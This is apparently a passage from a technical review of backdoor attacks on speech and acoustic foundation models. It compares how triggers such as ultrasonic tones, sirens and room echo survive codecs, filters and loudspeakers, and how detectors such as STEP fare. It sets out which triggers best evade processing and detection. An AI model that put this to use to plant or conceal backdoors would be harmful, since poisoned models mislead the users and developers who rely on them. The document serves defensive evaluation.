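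Moderately filtering the training data may only partly weaken a backdoor. Li and colleagues used a checkerboard of more and less heavily compressed squares as the trigger, and blurred all the images before training. Their stronger blur reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 80.73% for a fine checkerboard and to 96.21% for a coarse one. The audio equivalent of a coarse pattern would be something like a slow change in loudness or a shift in pitch, which a mild low-pass filter on the training recordings would barely change.

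## What survives a whole pipeline, and how can survival be tested?

Triggers made of speech itself, such as a particular voice or the echo of a room, are the most likely to survive a whole pipeline, and ultrasonic tones are the least likely. This is mostly a prediction, because the published tests either apply one processing step at a time or play the trigger through a loudspeaker. The closest test to a full pipeline is the phone call that Guo and colleagues made with a synthetic voice.

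### Three common pipelines

The table below shows how a telephone voice agent, a browser-based voice assistant and a service that transcribes uploaded files might process audio. These are typical combinations of the components described earlier, and individual products may differ.

| | Telephone agent | Browser assistant | Uploaded files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codec | G.711, often after AMR on a mobile phone | Opus | Whatever the user uploads, often MP3 or AAC |
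| Sampling rate | 8 kHz, then upsampled to 16 kHz | Usually 48 kHz, then reduced to 16 kHz | Often 44.1 kHz, then reduced to 16 kHz |
| Suppression and gain control | Often in the caller's phone | Usually in the browser | Often none |
| VAD | Detects when the caller stops talking | Detects when the user stops talking | Optional, removes long pauses |
| Features | Log-mel | Log-mel | Log-mel |

The next table shows how the five trigger families fare in these pipelines. "Measured" means that researchers tested one trigger of that kind against the pipeline's main source of damage, not against the whole pipeline.

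| Trigger | Telephone agent | Browser assistant | Uploaded files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone at 21 kHz | Lost (inferred) | Lost (inferred) | Lost (inferred) |
| Loud click or horn | Distorted, partly kept (inferred) | Kept under speech, uncertain in pauses (inferred) | Kept, except in long pauses if VAD is on (inferred) |
| Faint perturbation | Mostly lost on mobile calls (inferred) | Weakened, more so at low bit rates (inferred) | Partly kept (measured for one noise burst after MP3) |
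| Phase or delay change | Uncertain on mobile calls (inferred) | Mostly kept under loud speech (inferred) | Mostly kept (inferred) |
| Property of the speech | Mostly kept (measured for one synthetic voice) | Mostly kept (inferred) | Kept (inferred) |

Only two of the fifteen entries come from measurements. The MP3 result is for 16 kbps, far below the bit rate of most uploads, so ordinary MP3 compression should damage a trigger less.

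One published result comes close to measuring the loss of ultrasound. Chen and colleagues compared their room-echo attack with several older ones, including one that used a 21 kHz tone, by playing them all over the air. The ultrasonic attack became clearly less successful, which they attribute to distortion on the way to the microphone and to low-pass filtering. The experiment can't separate these causes. None of the three microphones in the study has a rated range above 20 kHz, so the tone may have been weak before any software received it.

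### Room echo under four kinds of processing

Chen and colleagues also ran one of the few tests that apply several kinds of processing to a single audio backdoor, in this case their room-echo attack, TrojanRoom. They applied four kinds of processing separately to clean and triggered clips, then gave the clips to one model that recognises ten commands and another that recognises 100 speakers.

| Processing | Settings | Attack success, commands | Attack success, speakers | Clean accuracy |
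|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 0–8 kHz, narrowing to 0.5–3 kHz | Above 75% | Above 99% | Plotted without values |
| Resampling and back | 16 kHz, falling to 2 kHz | Falls with the rate | Falls with the rate | Falls too |
| Rounding samples to fewer bits | 16 bits, falling to 4 | Falls with the bits | Falls with the bits | Falls too |
| Converting to mel features and back | 100 mel bands, falling to 20 | Down to 73.25% | Hardly changes | Plotted without values |

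Without this processing, the over-the-air attack succeeded 92.85% of the time on the command recogniser and 100% on the speaker recogniser. If the processing test started from about the same success rate, survival was at least 0.81 for commands after the band-pass filter and about 0.79 after the mel conversion. The narrowest filter removes more than a telephone line does, so this trigger survived the telephone band better than the actor's voice that Krčo and colleagues used.

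The mathematics of filtering explains why. An echo h and a filter g can act on speech x in either order with the same result:

g ∗ (h ∗ x) = h ∗ (g ∗ x)

Filtering the triggered speech gives the same result as filtering the clean speech and then adding the echo. The filter makes the words harder to recognise, but every frequency that remains still has its full echo.

Rounding doesn't follow this rule. Storing samples with b bits adds noise roughly 6b decibels below the loudest possible sound, or 24 decibels for 4 bits. In one of the rooms, an echo takes 1.29 seconds to fall by 60 decibels, so it drops below that noise after about half a second at most. With 8 bits, it would take up to about a second. This fits the decline in the table, though the noise also covers quiet speech, which would explain why clean accuracy fell too.

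The mel conversion rebuilds a waveform from the energies alone. Most of the echo should survive this because it appears as energy in later frames. *FlowMur* suggests a similar defence against its own faint, noise-like trigger, in which a neural network regenerates natural speech from the features. This defence is untested, but it might well stop that trigger and leave an echo intact.

An echo canceller was the only processing that targeted the trigger directly. Chen and colleagues used an adaptive filter that compares the recording with an undistorted reference and subtracts the echo. When the speakers of both the clean and the triggered clips were far from the microphone, clean accuracy and attack success both fell a great deal. When the speakers of the clean clips were close to the microphone, attack success fell but clean accuracy stayed steady. The tester's choice of clean clips therefore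 affects how much the defence appears to reduce clean accuracy. The defence also needs the undistorted speech as a reference, which a real system doesn't have.

Changes to the room weaken this trigger much more than changes to the recording. Rearranging the furniture greatly reduced attack success. In a simulation with echoes from ten rooms, models that recognize spoken commands gave the attacker's answer for 89.0% to 97.5% of clips with the echo they had learned, but only 36.7% to 68.8% with the echo of a room of similar size and materials. In one dissimilar room, the rate was 2.2%. A test that covered only codecs and filters would miss this weakness.

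### Loudspeakers as a test of processing

*FlowMur* includes one test, listed under filters, that deletes a chosen share of the audio samples and joins up the rest, rather than removing frequencies. At the same playback rate, deleting 20% makes the speech 1.25 times as fast and raises its pitch. As the share grew, the attack success rate fell, and clean accuracy fell significantly with it. No common codec or resampler does this to speech, so the result is little evidence of whether triggers survive either.

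The paper's loudspeaker tests are more informative. An iPhone played recorded commands with the trigger, and a MacBook one metre away recorded them:

| Condition | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digital file | 97.24% | 99.83% |
| Quiet laboratory | 94.81% | 82.67% |
| Restaurant | 72.69% | 63.56% |

The digital figures come from a separate experiment, so the survival rates of 0.83 and 0.64 are approximate. In the restaurant, the model got more than a quarter of the clean commands wrong, and the noise that caused those errors probably spoiled many triggered clips too. Volume also mattered. When people spoke live commands and a loudspeaker played the trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 57.96% at 45 decibels to 94.07% at 65 decibels.

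*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* describes an attack on a general speech model that other developers then adapt to their own tasks. The attacker doesn't know those tasks, so the trigger, a siren by default, simply makes the model's output useless. For transcription, a high word error rate means that the attack worked. The study also tested an unpoisoned model on the same 204 recordings, which makes it possible to separate the backdoor from ordinary damage:

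| Audio | Error rate, unpoisoned model | Error rate, poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, digital | 11.22% | 11.46% | 0.24 points |
| Clean, over the air | 15.30% | 16.56% | 1.26 points |
| Triggered, digital | 13.77% | 99.88% | 86.11 points |
| Triggered, over the air, one loudspeaker | 25.11% | 80.71% | 55.60 points |
| Triggered, over the air, two loudspeakers | 24.84% | 82.74% | 57.90 points |

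With one loudspeaker, the siren trigger's survival is 55.60 ÷ 86.11, or 0.65, after subtracting the unpoisoned model's error rate from the poisoned model's in each setting. Dividing the poisoned model's error rates without this subtraction gives 0.81, but that includes errors the siren also causes in an unpoisoned model when played in a room. Even 0.65 may overstate survival, because the siren was about as loud as the speech in the room and probably quieter than the speech in the digital clips.

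The same study deleted random frames as a defence. With 40% of frames deleted, the error rate was 99.7% on triggered speech and 83.2% on clean speech. The output was mostly wrong with or without the trigger, so the 99.7% alone does not show that the backdoor survived. This comparison with clean speech matters most for attacks that aim to cause errors, because any damage to the speech can be counted as the attack succeeding.

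### Triggers that are too stable or too fragile

Wang and colleagues use the way a trigger responds to processing to detect it. Their method, STEP, needs only the model's answers. It first mixes the incoming clip x with a random clean one:

mixed clip = αx + (1 − α) × random clip

where α sets the proportion. As in the first stage of *SpeechGuard*, an answer that rarely changes suggests a trigger. STEP uses three proportions with five random clips each.

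It then applies 11 milder distortions to the original clip, including noise, added echo, echo removal, resampling, low-pass filtering and speed changes. A good model should mostly give the same answer. If a distortion damages a fragile trigger, the answer goes back to what the speaker said. The software learns from clean clips how often answers normally change and flags clips that don't fit that pattern.

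The scores below give the probability, in percent, that a triggered clip looks more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing would score 50.

| Trigger | Mixing only | Mild distortions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tone | 99.84 | 89.52 | 99.97 |
| Emotional voice | 56.61 | 94.37 | 97.65 |
| Room echo | 58.13 | 94.04 | 95.67 |

Mixing in another person's speech exposes the tone trigger almost every time, and it exposes an environmental sound trigger just as reliably, at 99.86. Both triggers are separate sounds that remain recognisable beneath the added speech. Emotion and echo triggers are part of the original voice, so a second voice with a different emotion and no such echo obscures them. The mild distortions expose the emotion and echo triggers instead.

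This appears to contradict the tests in which the room echo withstood filters. The difference probably lies in the distortions used, because STEP's include adding an echo and removing one, and both alter this trigger directly. This is a guess, since Wang and colleagues don't report which distortions changed the answers. They also tried an older detector, TeCo, which uses a different set of distortions, and it scored only 4.77 on room echo, far worse than guessing. They attribute this to TeCo's distortions harming ordinary speech more than the triggers. If so, the echo withstood TeCo's distortions better than speech did but STEP's worse, and calling a trigger "robust" means little without naming the processing.

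Another older detector, SCALE-UP, turns up the volume and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. It did no better than chance in the main experiment, apparently because the models brought every clip to the same level before analysing it, which undid the volume change. On a speaker verifier without that adjustment, it scored above 98.

One of the study's seven triggers is supposedly ultrasonic and had an attack success rate of 100%. But the speech was recorded at 16 kHz, which raises the same doubt as Cai and colleagues' ultrasonic baseline.

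A trigger that withstands every distortion has to be prominent in the signal, and Wang and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to expose by mixing. They haven't tested the argument against an attacker who designs a trigger to evade both checks.

### What a fair test needs

A tester who wants to know whether a step, or a whole pipeline, stops a backdoor could proceed as follows.

1. Run the same clips through the model before and after processing, each in a version with the trigger and a version without it. Keep the answer for every clip, not just the totals.
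2. Measure clean accuracy on the processed clips, recorded at the same distance and in the same room as the triggered ones.
3. Count accidental activations among the processed clips without the trigger. Include sounds that resemble the trigger.
4. Record the codec, the encoder's version and settings, the bit rate and the number of times the audio was compressed. Test several bit rates.
5. Use the order of steps in the real system. Then repeat the test with one step missing at a time to find out which of them matters.
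6. Train several models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the starting weights and the order of the clips. Report each model's result.
7. Repeat the test with models whose training audio went through the same processing.

For a six-step pipeline, the fifth point requires seven runs per model, one with the complete pipeline and six that each leave out a different step. Testing every combination of steps would require 64 runs.

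Accidental activations can change the result completely. In the keyword example from the start, compression reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 49%, a survival of one half. Suppose the tester now finds that clean clips produce "stop" 1% of the time before compression and 30% after it. The compressed model says "stop" far too often, whatever it hears. A simple correction subtracts these activations:

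corrected survival = (A₁ − F₁) ÷ (A₀ − F₀)

where A is the attack success rate, F is the rate of accidental activation, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. This gives (49 − 30) ÷ (98 − 1), or about 0.20. (The figures are invented.) The differences between the poisoned and unpoisoned models in the siren experiment work in the same way, with a second model in place of the clean clips.

Sounds that resemble the trigger should be tested separately. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* reports such a test for a backdoor triggered by a beep followed by a bark. The full sequence produced a word error rate of 81.9%. The rate was 11.9% for the beep alone, 14.9% for the bark alone and 12.5% for the two in reverse order, all close to the 11.4% for clean speech. The bark alone raised an unpoisoned model's error rate to 18.6%, so the small increase in the poisoned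 model is not evidence that the bark activated the backdoor. Room echo poses a different problem because everyone who speaks in the room carries the trigger. Chen and colleagues therefore also tied the backdoor to a particular speaker or command, and measured clean accuracy on other people's speech with and without the echo.

The siren study directly measured the kind of mismatch that the seventh point is meant to reveal, because it varied the loudness of the trigger in training and at use independently. The word error rates of the poisoned models were:

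| Siren at use | Trained 10 decibels below the speech | Trained 20 decibels below the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 10 decibels below the speech | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| 20 decibels below the speech | 53.7% | 93.4% |

The model trained on the louder siren often failed to respond to the quieter one, but the model trained on the quieter siren responded to both. The quieter siren is therefore still usable as a trigger, although a tester with only the first model might conclude that turning the siren down by 10 decibels nearly halves the attack's success rate. The mismatch between training and test volume matters mostly when the test siren is quieter. The mismatch in the delay experiments by Xiong and colleagues also mattered mostly in one direction.

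Small differences in success rate mean little when a test uses few clips. When Wang and colleagues played triggers through a loudspeaker to a command recogniser, the tone worked in 27 of 30 recordings (90%) and the room echo in 28 of 30 (93.3%). With so few recordings, the tone's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

### Three models that average 53.2%

More clips don't help if the models themselves disagree. In the telephone-band test by Krčo and colleagues, the attack success rate after filtering was 53.2%, plus or minus 49.0 points over three training runs. It is tempting to read this as a trigger that half survives. Here are two sets of invented results with the same average:

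| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that agree | 50.2% | 53.2% | 56.2% | 53.2% | 3.0 points |
| Models that disagree | 1.0% | 60.4% | 98.2% | 53.2% | 49.0 points |

The standard deviation s comes from the distance of each result from the average:

s = √[((1.0 − 53.2)² + (60.4 − 53.2)² + (98.2 − 53.2)²) ÷ 2] = 49.0

In the first set, the filter weakens every model's backdoor by a similar amount. In the second, it practically disables one backdoor and leaves another almost untouched. A company would deploy only one of the three models, so the average for the second set doesn't show whether the filter would protect that model.

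Three runs are also too few to estimate the average precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about 122 percentage points either side of the average, more than the whole scale from 0% to 100%. The formula assumes a normal distribution, which these results clearly don't follow, but the average is still almost uninformative.

If the filter leaves the backdoor intact in one in three models, a tester who trains n models has a (2/3)ⁿ chance of seeing no surviving backdoor and wrongly concluding that the filter always works. That chance is 30% with three models, 13% with five and 2% with ten. Training ten large speech models takes a lot of compute, so a tester might use a small recogniser to estimate how much results vary between training runs, although a large model's results may vary more or less.

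### Why survival rates don't multiply

A codec and a noise suppressor that each halve the attack success rate on their own would together leave a quarter of it only if each step removed the same share of successes regardless of what the other had done.

Multiplying the survival values of separate steps can underestimate survival when two steps remove the same part of the signal. Filtering to the telephone band gave a survival of 0.59 for the actor's voice. A second pass through an identical, sharp filter removes almost nothing more, so survival should stay close to 0.59, whereas multiplication predicts 0.35. Pipelines often repeat a step in this way, for example when a mobile codec and a landline codec both limit the band.

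Two steps that each leave an attack working can also stop it when combined. For example, if a trigger has a strength of 10 and the model responds to anything above 4, a codec that lowers the strength by 4 leaves 6, and the attack works every time. A suppressor that lowers it by 4 has the same effect on its own. Each step has a survival of 1, so multiplying the two values predicts a survival of 1 for the pipeline, but applying both steps leaves a strength of 2 and the attack fails.

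A tester should record the result for every clip, because the totals for each step don't show whether the steps defeat the same clips. Suppose 100 triggered clips work before processing, 50 still work after the codec alone and 50 after VAD alone. Together, the two steps may leave 50 clips working if they defeat the same 50, or none if they defeat different ones. Even per-clip results can't predict the combined effect with certainty, because the VAD then receives audio that the codec has changed.

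Multiplying survivals averaged over several models adds another error. If a step leaves survivals of 0.01, 0.69 and 1.00 in three models, the average is 0.57. If a second step has the same effect on each model, multiplying the averages gives 0.32. Multiplying within each model gives 0.00, 0.48 and 1.00, an average of 0.49, with one of the three backdoors still fully intact.
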